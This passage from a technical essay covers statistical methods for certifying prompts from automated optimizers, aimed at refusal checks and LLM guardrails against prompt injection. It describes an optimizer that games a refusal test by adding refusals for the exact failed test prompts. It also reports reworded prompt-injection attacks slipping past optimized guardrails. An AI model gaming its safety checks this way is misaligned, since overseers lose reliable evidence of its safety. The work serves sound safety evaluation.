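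Reusing the selection set makes the error build up. With 16 items, the current prompt's score was on average 7.6 points too high in the first three generations and 13.6 points too high in the last ten, after adjusting for chance error in the starting prompt's score. In the first generation, before any items had been reused, adopted candidates' gains were overstated by 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. This agreement holds only on average. On Banking77, for example, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0.

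Later adoptions overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 expected on fresh items. Hu and Tang suggest that this is because the current prompt won partly by luck on these particular items, so a new candidate without the same luck has to be better just to match it. This effect, which they call lock-in, may protect the loop from some bad candidates, but it may also block good ones. In a trial with only three seeds, drawing new items every generation roughly doubled the number of adoptions and led to a smaller true gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

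I expect less of this protection in a refusal check with a fixed limit, because each candidate has to meet the limit rather than beat the current prompt's lucky score. If the 50 harmful prompts don't expose a weakness in the current prompt, candidates that inherit it will also pass.

### GEPA, MIPROv2 and stricter rules

The same problem appeared in the optimizers described at the start. Hu and Tang ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a larger Qwen model writing the prompts. In the first comparison, GEPA had a budget of 1,000 scored runs. With 16 validation items, its gain on TREC was 38.8 points in validation but 19.2 on held-out items. On Banking77, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. On GSM8K, the validation gain was 6.2 points for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse than the original. With 256 validation items, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

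With a budget of 2,250 runs, the 16-item version of GEPA collected 91 candidates, and its reported gain on TREC was 26.5 points too high. The 256-item version collected only nine candidates, but its final prompts were about as good. When GEPA started again from a prompt it had already optimized, the 16-item version reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

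MIPROv2's scores were less inflated, but it selected worse prompts with the small set. Its true gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the prompts it returned were on average 1.6 points worse than the original, although they had appeared 5 points better in validation.

The pre-registered study tested three stricter acceptance rules, and none beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The rules were an exact McNemar test at the 5% level, a select-then-confirm rule that picks the winner on half the items and requires it to win again on the other half, and a threshold calculated from a pilot run's estimates of μ and s. With 16 items, the calculated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. The McNemar test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy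 on the two TREC settings because it accepted almost no candidates.

In separate tests of single decisions on fresh items, the calculated threshold beat greedy by 0.77 points per decision with 16 items. It adopted a candidate in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy, but more than half of the candidates it adopted were harmful.

These results don't justify using a greedy rule for refusals, because a stricter rule lost accuracy by missing improvements, which matters less in a refusal check. The McNemar test in these experiments didn't correct for choosing among four candidates or for reusing the items, so its nominal 5% error rate didn't apply. Methods such as Learn-then-Test and reusable holdouts address these problems, and PACE, an acceptance test that Hu and Tang included in the single-decision comparison, is designed for stopping early.

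### Measuring the winner on unused prompts

Hu and Tang recommend scoring the final prompt on items that the loop never used for selection. Scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 such items takes 128 runs, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses on its candidates. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Shrinking the loop's own scores removed most of the average bias without extra runs, but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings.

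Sixty-four new prompts would be too few to check refusals. Even if the winner refused all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 4.6%, which doesn't rule out the candidate with a 3% failure rate.

New prompts also don't correct a biased measurement. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study decisions whose benefits researchers estimate with a predictive model. They prove that the winner's curse can remain even if researchers choose a policy with one sample and evaluate it with another, because the models used for choosing and evaluating can share errors that favor the chosen policy. In their simulation of matching refugees to cities, no policy could do better than random assignment, but the standard evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%.

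A refusal grader could cause a similar error. If it labels harmful answers as refusals because they open with an apology, a candidate that produces such answers will look safe on both the old and new prompts. To catch this, a person needs to read some of the answers that the grader labelled as refusals.

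## Certifying a candidate when the test set is reused

Unused prompts give a fair measurement of the winner, but only after the optimizer has chosen it. If the winner then fails, testing the runner-up on the same prompts creates another chance of a false pass. A developer can instead certify candidates first and choose afterwards. Certifying a candidate means concluding, with a stated error rate, that its true failure rate is within the limit.

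### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, give a general procedure for this. They designed it for tuning the settings of a trained model, but it works for any finite list of options. With 40 candidates and a 3% limit, the steps are:

1. Fix the list of candidates before running any of them on the harmful test prompts.
2. For each candidate, set up the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, with a true failure rate above 3%.
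3. Compute a p-value for each candidate. If the candidate fails on k of n prompts, this is the probability that a candidate with a failure rate of exactly 3% would fail k times or fewer.
4. Apply a correction that keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, and certify the candidates that still reach significance.
5. Adopt any certified candidate.

Because step 5 allows any certified candidate to be chosen, an optimizer can pick the one with the best task score. With at least 95% probability, every certified candidate is within the failure-rate limit, including that one. This guarantee holds even if the developer measures task scores on the same data, though the winner's measured task score will tend to be too high.

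Angelopoulos and colleagues use a p-value that works for any loss between 0 and 1. For a candidate with no failures, it equals the binomial p-value in step 3, but otherwise it can be up to 2.7 times as large. Refusal results are pass or fail, so the binomial p-value is better.

With the Bonferroni correction for 40 candidates, certifying a candidate that has no failures in the test takes 220 prompts instead of 99. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1% completes 220 prompts without a failure only 11% of the time, so a practical design has to allow some failures.

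### Bonferroni, Holm and fixed-sequence testing

Step 4 works with any correction that controls the family-wise error rate. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 5%/40. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/40, the next with 5%/39 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Fixed-sequence testing puts the candidates in order beforehand, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. On 521 harmful prompts, the three procedures allow these numbers of failures:

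| Procedure | Failures allowed in 521 prompts |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 4 |
| Holm | 4 at first, 5 once nine candidates have passed, 6 once 30 have passed |
| Fixed sequence | 9, until a candidate exceeds it |

Holm certifies every candidate that Bonferroni does, and sometimes more. If 30 of the 40 candidates have a 1% failure rate and their results are independent, Bonferroni certifies about 12 of them on average and Holm about 17. One of the extra candidates may score higher on the task than any that Bonferroni certifies. But if no candidate meets Bonferroni's threshold, Holm certifies nothing either.

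The result of fixed-sequence testing depends on the order of the candidates. If the first candidate has a 1% failure rate, it passes 96% of the time, compared with 40% under Bonferroni. But if the developer orders the candidates by task score and the ten with a 3% failure rate come first, as in the earlier example, testing stops at the first candidate 95% of the time and never reaches the 30 sound ones. Ordering by failures on a separate set of harmful prompts would work better. Any order keeps the error guarantee as long as the developer chooses it without looking at the certification results.

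Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe compromises. A developer can start the sequence at several points and divide the 5% allowed error among them, or draw a graph that specifies which other candidates receive a candidate's share of the error once it is certified.

### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, applied these methods to choosing a prompt, and knew of no earlier work that had. Their framework takes a fixed set of candidate prompts and returns those whose risk is below a limit with high probability. They distinguish the loss, a score for one response, from the risk, which summarizes the losses over all responses. The developer can choose among several measures of risk:

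- the mean loss, which the framework bounds with Learn-then-Test;
- value at risk, the loss at a chosen percentile;
- conditional value at risk, the average loss beyond that percentile;
- the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly losses fall across users.

The chatbot experiment tested 20 candidate prompts on 3,500 user queries. Certification required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of a prompt's responses would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. On held-out queries, the prompt with the highest helpfulness score fell short of the 92.5% requirement, while the most helpful certified prompt met it.

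The other measures add little when each result is either a refusal or a failure. The mean loss is then the failure rate. A limit on the 92.5th percentile would accept any failure rate up to 7.5%, so it can't distinguish a candidate that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time. The average over the worst 7.5% of responses is the failure rate divided by 0.075. The Gini coefficient is 0.99 for the 1% candidate and 0.97 for the 3% candidate, so an upper limit on it would favour the worse one. These measures are more useful when a grader scores the severity of each answer.

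Zollo and colleagues note that the framework may return no prompts, that the loss function has to measure the right thing, and that the test data must come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. The framework also needs the list of prompts in advance, which an optimizer usually doesn't have.

### Candidates written in response to test results

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that statistical theory assumes analysts choose their hypotheses before the data are gathered, while in practice they form new ones after looking at earlier results. An optimizer like GEPA does the same when it writes a candidate using feedback on the previous one.

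Suppose the optimizer gives its reflection model the harmful test prompts that a candidate failed on, and the model adds an instruction to refuse those particular requests. The new candidate passes the test, but its failure rate on other requests may be no lower. Its p-value is meaningless, and dividing the error rate by 40 doesn't fix this, because the calculation assumes that the test prompts had no influence on the candidate.

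Hiding the failed prompts helps, but even a pass or a rejection reveals something about the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how to account for this by counting the possible next steps. If the earlier results fit into k bits, they can lead to at most 2^k different next steps, and a correction that covers all of them is valid.

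For a refusal check that reveals only pass or reject, the count is simple. With the optimizer's other data and random choices held fixed, each sequence of passes and rejections leads to one particular next candidate. A developer could in principle list every candidate the optimizer might write, and apply a Bonferroni correction to the whole list. If the loop ends at the first pass, every earlier result must have been a rejection, so the list has only 40 entries and the ordinary correction is enough. Each further acceptance makes the list much longer. These are the requirements for certifying a failure rate below 3% over 40 checks. The last column is for a plan that also passes a 1% candidate at least 95% of the time:

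| Loop ends after | Candidates it might write | Clean prompts needed | Prompts with some failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 acceptance | 40 | 220 | about 1,070 |
| 2 acceptances | 820 | 319 | about 1,480 |
| 3 acceptances | 10,700 | 403 | about 1,820 |
| 40 checks, however many pass | 1.1 trillion | 1,009 | about 4,230 |

A developer could avoid the problem by testing each candidate on new prompts, which Rogers, Srebro and their coauthors call sample splitting in the work described below. For 40 candidates, that would require writing about 42,800 harmful prompts and running each one once. Reusing one set requires writing at most 4,230 prompts, but every candidate has to answer all of them, which takes up to about 169,000 model runs.

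### The reusable holdout

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout algorithm in the 2015 work, gives the analyst numerical estimates while limiting what they reveal about the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely but can access the holdout set only through the algorithm.

For each query, such as a candidate's failure rate, Thresholdout computes the average on both the training set and the holdout set. If the difference is below a threshold (0.01, for example) plus random noise, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with noise added and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering. The noise keeps any single holdout item from affecting the answers much.

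Queries therefore use up the budget only when they reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which suits a refusal check better. It would reduce the budget only when a candidate fails more often on the holdout set than on the training set.

With enough data, the reusable holdout supports many more adaptive queries than naive reuse. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of queries that n samples can support grows in proportion to n² with the reusable holdout, compared with n under naive reuse. But refusal checks have far too little data for this. For 40 queries, estimates accurate to one percentage point, a 5% error rate and a budget of a single charge, the main theorem in the 2015 paper requires about 124 million holdout prompts.

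### Guess-and-Check

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that even improved versions of these worst-case bounds beat sample splitting only with large datasets and many queries. Their alternative, Guess-and-Check, guesses the answer by any method and checks the guess against the holdout set.

A guess consists of an estimate and a margin of error, both based on the training data. Guess-and-Check computes an estimate and a margin of error from the holdout data. If the guessed interval covers the holdout interval, the method releases the guess unchanged. Otherwise it counts a failure and releases the holdout estimate, rounded to a grid to reveal less about the holdout data.

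Each query gets a share of the total error rate, δ. After i earlier checks, f of which failed, that share is

β = δ × c_i × c_f / ν, where c_j = 6 / [π²(j + 1)²]

Here ν is an upper limit on the number of histories with i checks and f failures. It is the number of ways to place the failures among the checks, multiplied by the number of grid points at each failure. The weights c_j add up to 1, so the shares total at most δ, however long the process runs.

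A failed check raises the number of prompts needed for later checks much more than a successful one does. With a total error rate of 5%, the first query gets 1.8 percentage points of it, and certifying a failure rate below 3% at that level takes 132 clean prompts. After 39 successful checks, it takes 374. If the answer is rounded to the nearest percentage point, a single failure on the first check raises the requirement to 374 for the next query.

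The holdout margin grows as the shares shrink. The process ends when a check fails and no rounding would keep the released interval valid. An analyst can delay this by guessing wider intervals after each failure.

In experiments with simulated data, Rogers and colleagues found that Guess-and-Check answered more queries than sample splitting once the dataset had at least 2,000 items. With 30,000 items, only four of 40,000 queries failed the check. However, these experiments allowed errors of 5 to 17 percentage points, which is too coarse to tell 1% from 3%. For queries whose true average was 0.9, a bound that accounts for their lower variance increased the number of answerable queries almost 100-fold. Refusal checks with failure rates near zero should benefit in the same way, because their variance is also low.

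### CPS and CRISP

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply these methods in a prompt optimizer in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. They optimize guardrails, which are language models that read a message and answer BLOCK or ALLOW according to a system prompt. They aim to let through as many benign messages as possible while keeping the share of attacks missed below a limit. A missed attack corresponds to a failure in a refusal check, and the benign pass rate replaces the task score.

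The researchers split each dataset at random, with 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. They set the total error rate for the missed-attack limit at 10%.

CPS (certified prompt search) applies Learn-then-Test to prompts written by an optimizer. It draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs GEPA on each, which produces 20 prompts. It then tests each prompt on the certification set and computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound at an error rate of 0.5%, the Bonferroni share. Among the prompts whose bound is within the limit, CPS returns the one that passes the most benign messages. If no prompt qualifies, it abstains. The guarantee is straightforward because the certification data are not used to write the prompts.

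CRISP, the adaptive method, uses the certification results to guide its rewrites. It starts from a simple prompt and runs for 20 rounds, each with up to two rewrites. One takes the certified prompt with the best benign pass rate on the training data and tries to make it less strict. The other takes the uncertified prompt with the fewest missed attacks and tries to make it stricter. The rewriting model gets examples only from the training set.

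A modified Guess-and-Check tests each new prompt:

1. It computes an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If this is above the limit, the prompt is uncertified, and CRISP doesn't touch the certification set or charge anything.
2. Otherwise, it computes the same kind of bound on the certification set. If the training bound is the higher of the two, it releases the training bound.
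3. If not, it counts a failure and releases a rounded certification rate plus the training margin. If no valid rounding exists, the search stops.

CRISP uses the benign half of the certification set only once, for the final choice among certified prompts.

### How well they worked

The main experiments covered two prompt-injection datasets, in which attackers try to override a model's instructions. BIPIA provided 903 attacks for certification and 294 for the final test, and Deepset provided 149 and 55. The table gives the share of attacks missed and then the share of benign messages passed, both on the final test:

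| Dataset and guardrail model | Limit | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% |
| | 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% |
| | 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% |
| BIPIA, GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | abstained | 1%, 78% |
| | 20% | abstained | 14%, 85% |
| | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% |
| Deepset, GPT-4o mini | 10% | abstained | 2%, 83% |
| | 20% | 5%, 97% | 13%, 95% |
| | 30% | 16%, 96% | 11%, 96% |
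| Deepset, GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | abstained | 4%, 94% |
| | 20% | 9%, 99% | 5%, 99% |
| | 30% | 15%, 100% | 9%, 100% |

CPS abstained in four of the 12 settings and CRISP in none. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test, as did the prompts for two other tasks, detecting leaked system prompts and leaked personal information, at a 30% limit. By comparison, GEPA on its own missed 33% and 40% of the BIPIA attacks with the two models. (GEPA was maximizing average accuracy and had no limit to respect.)

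The final tests are too small to confirm the tightest limits independently. If a prompt misses 2 of Deepset's 55 attacks, matching the 4% in the table, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 11%.

A better test of the guarantee came from drawing 50 new random splits of BIPIA and running CRISP on each with GPT-4o mini. With a 20% limit, CRISP abstained once, and the other 49 prompts all stayed within the limit on held-out attacks. With a 30% limit, all 50 did. The guarantee promises only 90%. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half of what the limits allowed, so CRISP appears to be quite conservative. (The splits reuse many of the same messages, so they aren't 50 independent experiments.)

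Some of that caution comes from small samples. On Deepset, CPS can certify a prompt at the 10% limit only if the prompt misses at most five of 149 attacks, a measured rate of 3.4%. CRISP is stricter because when a check succeeds, it releases the bound from the training set, which has only 58 attacks. By the formula above, after four checks even a prompt that catches all 58 has a training bound above 10%, so CRISP can't certify any more prompts, however many rounds remain.

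More rounds often added little, even with a larger dataset. In a longer run on BIPIA with a 20% limit, the selected prompt's benign pass rate rose from 50% after one round to 83% after ten, and the next 30 rounds didn't change the selection.

### What a 3% limit would require

None of these experiments used a limit below 10%, but the limit in the running example is 3%. CPS could certify a candidate at that limit with a set the size of BIPIA's. With 903 harmful prompts, 20 candidates and the same 10% error rate, it could allow up to 14 failures, and a candidate with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 96% of the time.

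CRISP would need much more data. When a check fails, a valid rounding exists only if the training margin is larger than √[ln(2/β) / (2m)], where m is the number of harmful prompts in the certification set. Under a 3% limit, the training margin can't exceed three percentage points, so with a 5% total error rate, even the first failed check would end the search unless the certification set had more than 2,600 harmful prompts.

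I would use CPS for a refusal check unless the fixed pool repeatedly yields no candidate that can be certified. CPS needs fewer harmful prompts, and a developer can verify its guarantee with a binomial calculator.

### Random outputs and repeated attempts

Jawad and colleagues assume that the guardrail always gives the same answer to the same message. They run it at temperature 0 and list random outputs as an open problem. Larsen's repeated runs suggest that the assumption isn't strictly true even at that temperature.

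If the CPS test draws prompts independently and runs each one once, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution even when the model's outputs are random. The failure rate is then an average over both prompts and outputs. Zollo and colleagues make only the weaker assumption that testing and deployment use the same temperature. The same reasoning probably extends to CRISP if the randomness in each run is independent of the other runs.

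When outputs are random, a loop can also break the guarantee by rerunning a rejected candidate and keeping the better result. This tests the candidate twice, so on the 521-prompt plan, a 3% candidate's chance of passing could rise from 4.9% to almost 10%. Each rerun therefore needs its own share of the error rate.

A certificate also covers only one attempt per request. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts with 30 BIPIA attacks, each reworded up to 100 times, and counted an attack as successful if any version got through. MIPROv2's prompt let through 80% of the attacks within 40 attempts, and GEPA's did so within 100. The CRISP prompt with a 10% limit let through at most 7%, but that is 2 attacks out of 30, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate is almost 20%. CRISP's prompt for this model and limit also blocked 42% of benign messages in the main experiment, which probably accounts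 for some of its resistance.

### Test prompts from a different distribution

The more serious assumption is that the test prompts are independent draws from the requests the system will face. The researchers ensured that the prompts came from the same distribution by shuffling one pool of messages and splitting it into three. However, they removed only exact duplicates, not close variants, and many of the system-prompt attacks came from a tool that generates them with a few standard techniques. The final tests therefore show that the statistics work, but provide little evidence about new kinds of attack.

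Zollo and colleagues offer a partial correction for a change in distribution. It requires unlabelled requests from the new distribution and assumes that a given request has the same expected loss in both settings. The method estimates how much more common each type of request is in the new data, resamples the old data to match, and widens the bound to allow for errors in that estimate.

They tried this on toxicity, using 40,000 scored queries from an ordinary chatbot dataset and about 39,000 unscored queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The uncorrected bound on median toxicity failed because it was 0.00078, slightly below the 0.00083 they measured on the provocative queries. The corrected bound held, but at 0.0154 it was almost 19 times the measured value. A bound that loose would not work for a refusal check with a 3% limit, even if the developer could collect 39,000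 real harmful requests.

Attackers also adapt their inputs to the system they face. Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee covers neither this nor a change in the underlying model. A hosted model can change without the developer's knowledge, so a certificate should record the model version and the date. The developer should repeat the test when the model or the kind of attack changes.

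## Stopping a refusal check early

The 521-prompt plan uses 521 model runs on every candidate, even one that fails half of the first 20 prompts. A developer who watches the results will want to stop once the answer looks clear. Stopping early can save almost half the runs, but an ordinary test's error guarantee no longer holds if the developer uses the results to decide when to stop.

### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

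Suppose a candidate has a true failure rate of 3%, which is just unacceptable. The developer is willing to run up to 521 harmful prompts, recalculates the exact p-value after each one, and passes the candidate as soon as the p-value drops below 5%. The candidate then passes if it has no failures after 99 prompts, at most one after 157, at most two after 208, and so on up to nine after 521. Each of these rules alone would pass it slightly less than 5% of the time. Together they give it ten chances:

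| Prompts run so far | Chance that the 3% candidate has passed |
|---|---|
| 99 | 4.9% |
| 208 | 9.3% |
| 303 | 11.7% |
| 521 | 15.4% |

If there were no upper limit on the number of prompts, the candidate would be certain to pass eventually. Running another 100 prompts because the result was borderline is a milder version of the same mistake.

Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only at a sample size fixed in advance. An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee however often the developer checks the results and whenever testing stops.

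### Early rejection and early certification

Under the 521-prompt plan, a developer can reject a candidate at its tenth failure without changing either error rate, because the candidate can no longer pass. A candidate with a 3% failure rate reaches its tenth failure after about 330 prompts on average. SE-Agent after its self-evolution, with a failure rate of 45.6%, would reach it after about 22.

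Passing a candidate early is much harder. Even after 500 clean prompts, the plan can't pass the candidate, because the last 21 could all be failures. A test designed for early stopping can pass a candidate sooner, but it needs at least 99 clean prompts to keep the 3% candidate's chance of passing below 5%, or 220 with the Bonferroni correction for 40 candidates.

A 50-prompt check can't certify a 3% limit at the usual 5% error rate with any stopping rule, but it can still detect a candidate whose refusal rate has collapsed.

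### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, tracks how much better one failure rate explains the results than another. In the running example, the ratio is

probability of the results at 3% / probability of the results at 1%

It starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 3, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If α is the permitted chance of rejecting the 1% candidate and β the permitted chance of passing the 3% candidate, the developer

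- rejects when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α;
- passes when it falls to β/(1 − α);
- runs another prompt otherwise.

With both errors set at 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19. A clean run passes after 145 prompts. Each failure triples the ratio, and it takes about 54 further refusals to bring it back down. These are the resulting stopping points:

| Failures so far | Pass at prompt | Reject if the latest failure came by prompt |
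|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | never |
| 1 | 200 | never |
| 2 | 254 | never |
| 3 | 309 | 20 |
| 4 | 364 | 75 |
| 5 | 419 | 129 |

Very bad candidates go quickly. The evolved SE-Agent would need about seven prompts, and a candidate with a 10% failure rate about 37.

Wald also gave an approximation for the average length of the test. The logarithm of the ratio starts at 0, and the test ends when it reaches about ±2.94. For the 1% candidate, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.0092 per prompt. Allowing for the 5% of tests that end at the wrong limit, the average net change is 2.65, which takes about 290 prompts. For the 3% candidate, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.0132 per prompt, so the test takes about 200 prompts.

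The approximation assumes that the ratio stops exactly at a limit. When a candidate passes, the ratio stops close to the limit, because each refusal changes it by only 2%. But a failure triples the ratio, so a rejected candidate usually overshoots 19 by a wide margin. Overshoot makes the test a little longer and wrong rejections less common. By a more exact calculation, the averages are about 300 and 230 prompts, and the 1% candidate is wrongly rejected about 3.4% of the time instead of 5%. The 3% candidate still passes about 5% of the time.

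*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes the same test for detecting when an AI agent has become worse at its tasks. In its example, checking whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80% takes about 109 trials with a fixed sample size, while Wald's test needs about 52 on average if the agent is unchanged. By the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, which the paper also cites, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either success rate.

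The theorem doesn't cover rates between the two. The test takes longest, about 440 prompts on average, when the true failure rate is about 1.8%, because failures then push the ratio up about as fast as refusals pull it down. A candidate with a 2% failure rate passes about 40% of the time, as it does under the fixed plan, so you still have to decide whether 2% is acceptable when you test sequentially.

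A single test can also run long. About 11% of tests on a 1% candidate are still undecided after 521 prompts. A developer can cap the number of prompts and reject any candidate still undecided at the cap. This can't increase false passes, and a cap of 1,000 prompts adds less than one percentage point to the false rejection rate for the 1% candidate.

Here is the cost of checking the 40 candidates if 30 have a 1% failure rate and ten have a 3% rate. The corrected designs allow a false-pass rate of 0.125% per candidate, the Bonferroni share:

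| Design | Average prompts, 1% candidate | Average prompts, 3% candidate | Runs for all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 5% error | 521 | 521 | 20,840 |
| Fixed, stopped at the tenth failure | about 520 | 330 | about 19,000 |
| Wald, 5% error | 300 | 230 | about 11,000 |
| Fixed, corrected | 1,070 | 1,070 | about 42,800 |
| Wald, corrected | 680 | 260 | about 23,000 |

The prompts must come in random order. If a test set begins with 150 requests that every model refuses, every candidate passes before reaching the hard ones. The developer can run 20 prompts at once and check after each batch, which wastes a few runs but keeps the test valid. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate models, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that testing in stages can take longer even when it uses fewer runs, and that comparing two models of similar quality may require almost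 the full benchmark.

### A test as a series of bets

A more flexible way to build an anytime-valid test is to bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null is that the candidate is unsafe, meaning it fails to refuse at least 3% of the time. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each prompt that the candidate will refuse. One such bet multiplies the wealth by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, after a refusal and by 1/3 after a failure.

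At a failure rate of exactly 3%, the average multiplier is

0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (1/3) = 1

so the game is fair. At any higher failure rate, the developer loses money on average. Wealth that keeps growing is therefore evidence that the null is false.

By Ville's inequality, if the wealth starts at 1, can't go negative and isn't expected to grow, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, a developer who stops betting when the wealth reaches 20 has an average final wealth of at most 1, because no stopping rule can make a fair or losing game profitable. Since the wealth can't go negative, the chance of finishing with 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every prompt and pass the candidate when the wealth reaches 20, with a false-pass rate of at most 5%.

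With the bet above, this takes 147 prompts without a failure, and each failure adds about 54 to the number of refusals needed. The numbers are almost the same as in Wald's test because the multipliers are the inverse of his. Unlike Wald's test, the betting test has no rejection limit. The developer can give up on a candidate at any point, for example because its task score is poor or the budget has run out, and the guarantee still holds.

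Allowing the check to stop early makes a candidate with a 1% refusal rate less likely to pass. It has about an 85% chance of reaching a wealth of 20 within 521 prompts, compared with a 96% chance of passing the fixed plan.

The number of prompts needed also depends on the size of the bet. The largest bet multiplies the wealth by 1/0.97 after a refusal and by zero after a failure. It needs only 99 refusals in a row, but it can't recover from a failure, so it is equivalent to the no-failures rule. A developer may change the bet between prompts as long as each bet is set before the next result is known. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) splits the starting wealth among several bet sizes and adds up the resulting wealth, which is also valid, but choosing the most profitable bet after seeing the results is not.

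The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have, say, a 95% chance of all containing the true failure rate. To build one, a developer runs a betting test against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates that have not been rejected. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, these intervals remain valid if the developer stops as soon as one looks narrow enough.

Bayesian methods also allow an update after every answer. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies this approach to refusals of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Its method starts from a prior in which the model almost always or almost never refuses a given request, then chooses which request to run next. The method is useful for learning about a fixed list of requests, but its conclusions depend on the prior, and a posterior probability of 95% doesn't by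 itself limit false passes to 5% for every candidate.

### Betting on discordant pairs

A comparison with the current prompt can also work as a betting game. As in McNemar's test, only discordant pairs count. Under the null hypothesis that the candidate is no worse, a discordant pair is at least as likely to be a repaired failure as a new one. The developer bets a fraction λ of the wealth on each pair being a new failure, so the wealth is multiplied by

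- 1 + λ after a new failure;
- 1 − λ after a repaired failure.

The developer rejects the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. With λ = 0.5 and no repaired failures, that takes eight new failures, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. McNemar's exact test needs only five at a fixed sample size. For a candidate with 2% new failures and no repairs, detecting the rise with 80% power takes about 510 prompts, compared with 335 for McNemar's test. A larger bet, with λ close to 1, also needs only five new failures, but a single repaired failure then removes nearly all the wealth.

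This test can flag a problem early, but if it finds none, that doesn't show the candidate is acceptable. Establishing that still requires a non-inferiority test, which needs at least 149 prompts for a two-point margin.

### Error rates for an open-ended series

Anytime validity covers repeated looks at one candidate, but not tests of many candidates. The Bonferroni correction accounts for testing many, but the developer must know the number of candidates in advance, and some loops have no planned end.

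The solution is to give each new test a smaller share of the total error rate, with shares that never add up to more than the total. Wu and colleagues use

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

for the kth test, where δ is the total. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and the fortieth about 0.003%. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses a schedule that shrinks more slowly in the long run:

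δ_k = δ / [3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)]

Small shares are less expensive than they look, because the number of clean prompts grows only with the logarithm of 1/α_k. These are the minimum numbers of clean prompts for a 3% limit:

| Candidate | Equal shares for 40 | Wu and colleagues | Sengupta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 220 | 122 | 115 |
| 10th | 220 | 253 | 272 |
| 40th | 220 | 342 | 346 |
| 100th | no error rate left | 402 | 391 |

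For a loop with a known length of 40, equal shares are simpler and usually need fewer samples. The schedules make sense when the loop might continue indefinitely.

Wu and colleagues show that the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run is then at most δ, provided that each test is valid given everything that came before. Rejected and interrupted tests count too, and the count has to continue when the program restarts. The developer has to assign each test its share of δ before seeing the results.

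Testing each candidate on new harmful prompts satisfies the validity condition. Wu and colleagues also allow fresh random draws from a fixed pool, but the certificate then covers only the failure rate on that pool. If the optimizer reuses the same prompts, the test needs the larger corrections from the previous section, and early stopping can increase them further. The optimizer can learn more about the test set from the number of prompts a test took than from a pass or reject result, so the developer should hide that number from it.

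Wu and colleagues simulated 40 rounds of adjusting a numerical integration program's settings without such controls. When runs adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of them adopted at least one that was no improvement.

### PACE

*PACE* (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation; ZayxShawn, 2026) applies the discordant-pair bet to agents that rewrite their own prompts. It tests for improvement, so the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the current prompt. The wealth grows by 50% when only the candidate solves a problem and shrinks by 50% when only the current prompt does. PACE adopts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the problems run out first.

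The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models with 40 development problems, and a separate set of 120 problems to measure whether each adopted change had really helped. In one setting, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. These are the averages over five runs on school maths problems:

| Model and rule | Changes adopted per run | Adopted changes that didn't help | Gain in accuracy |
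|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
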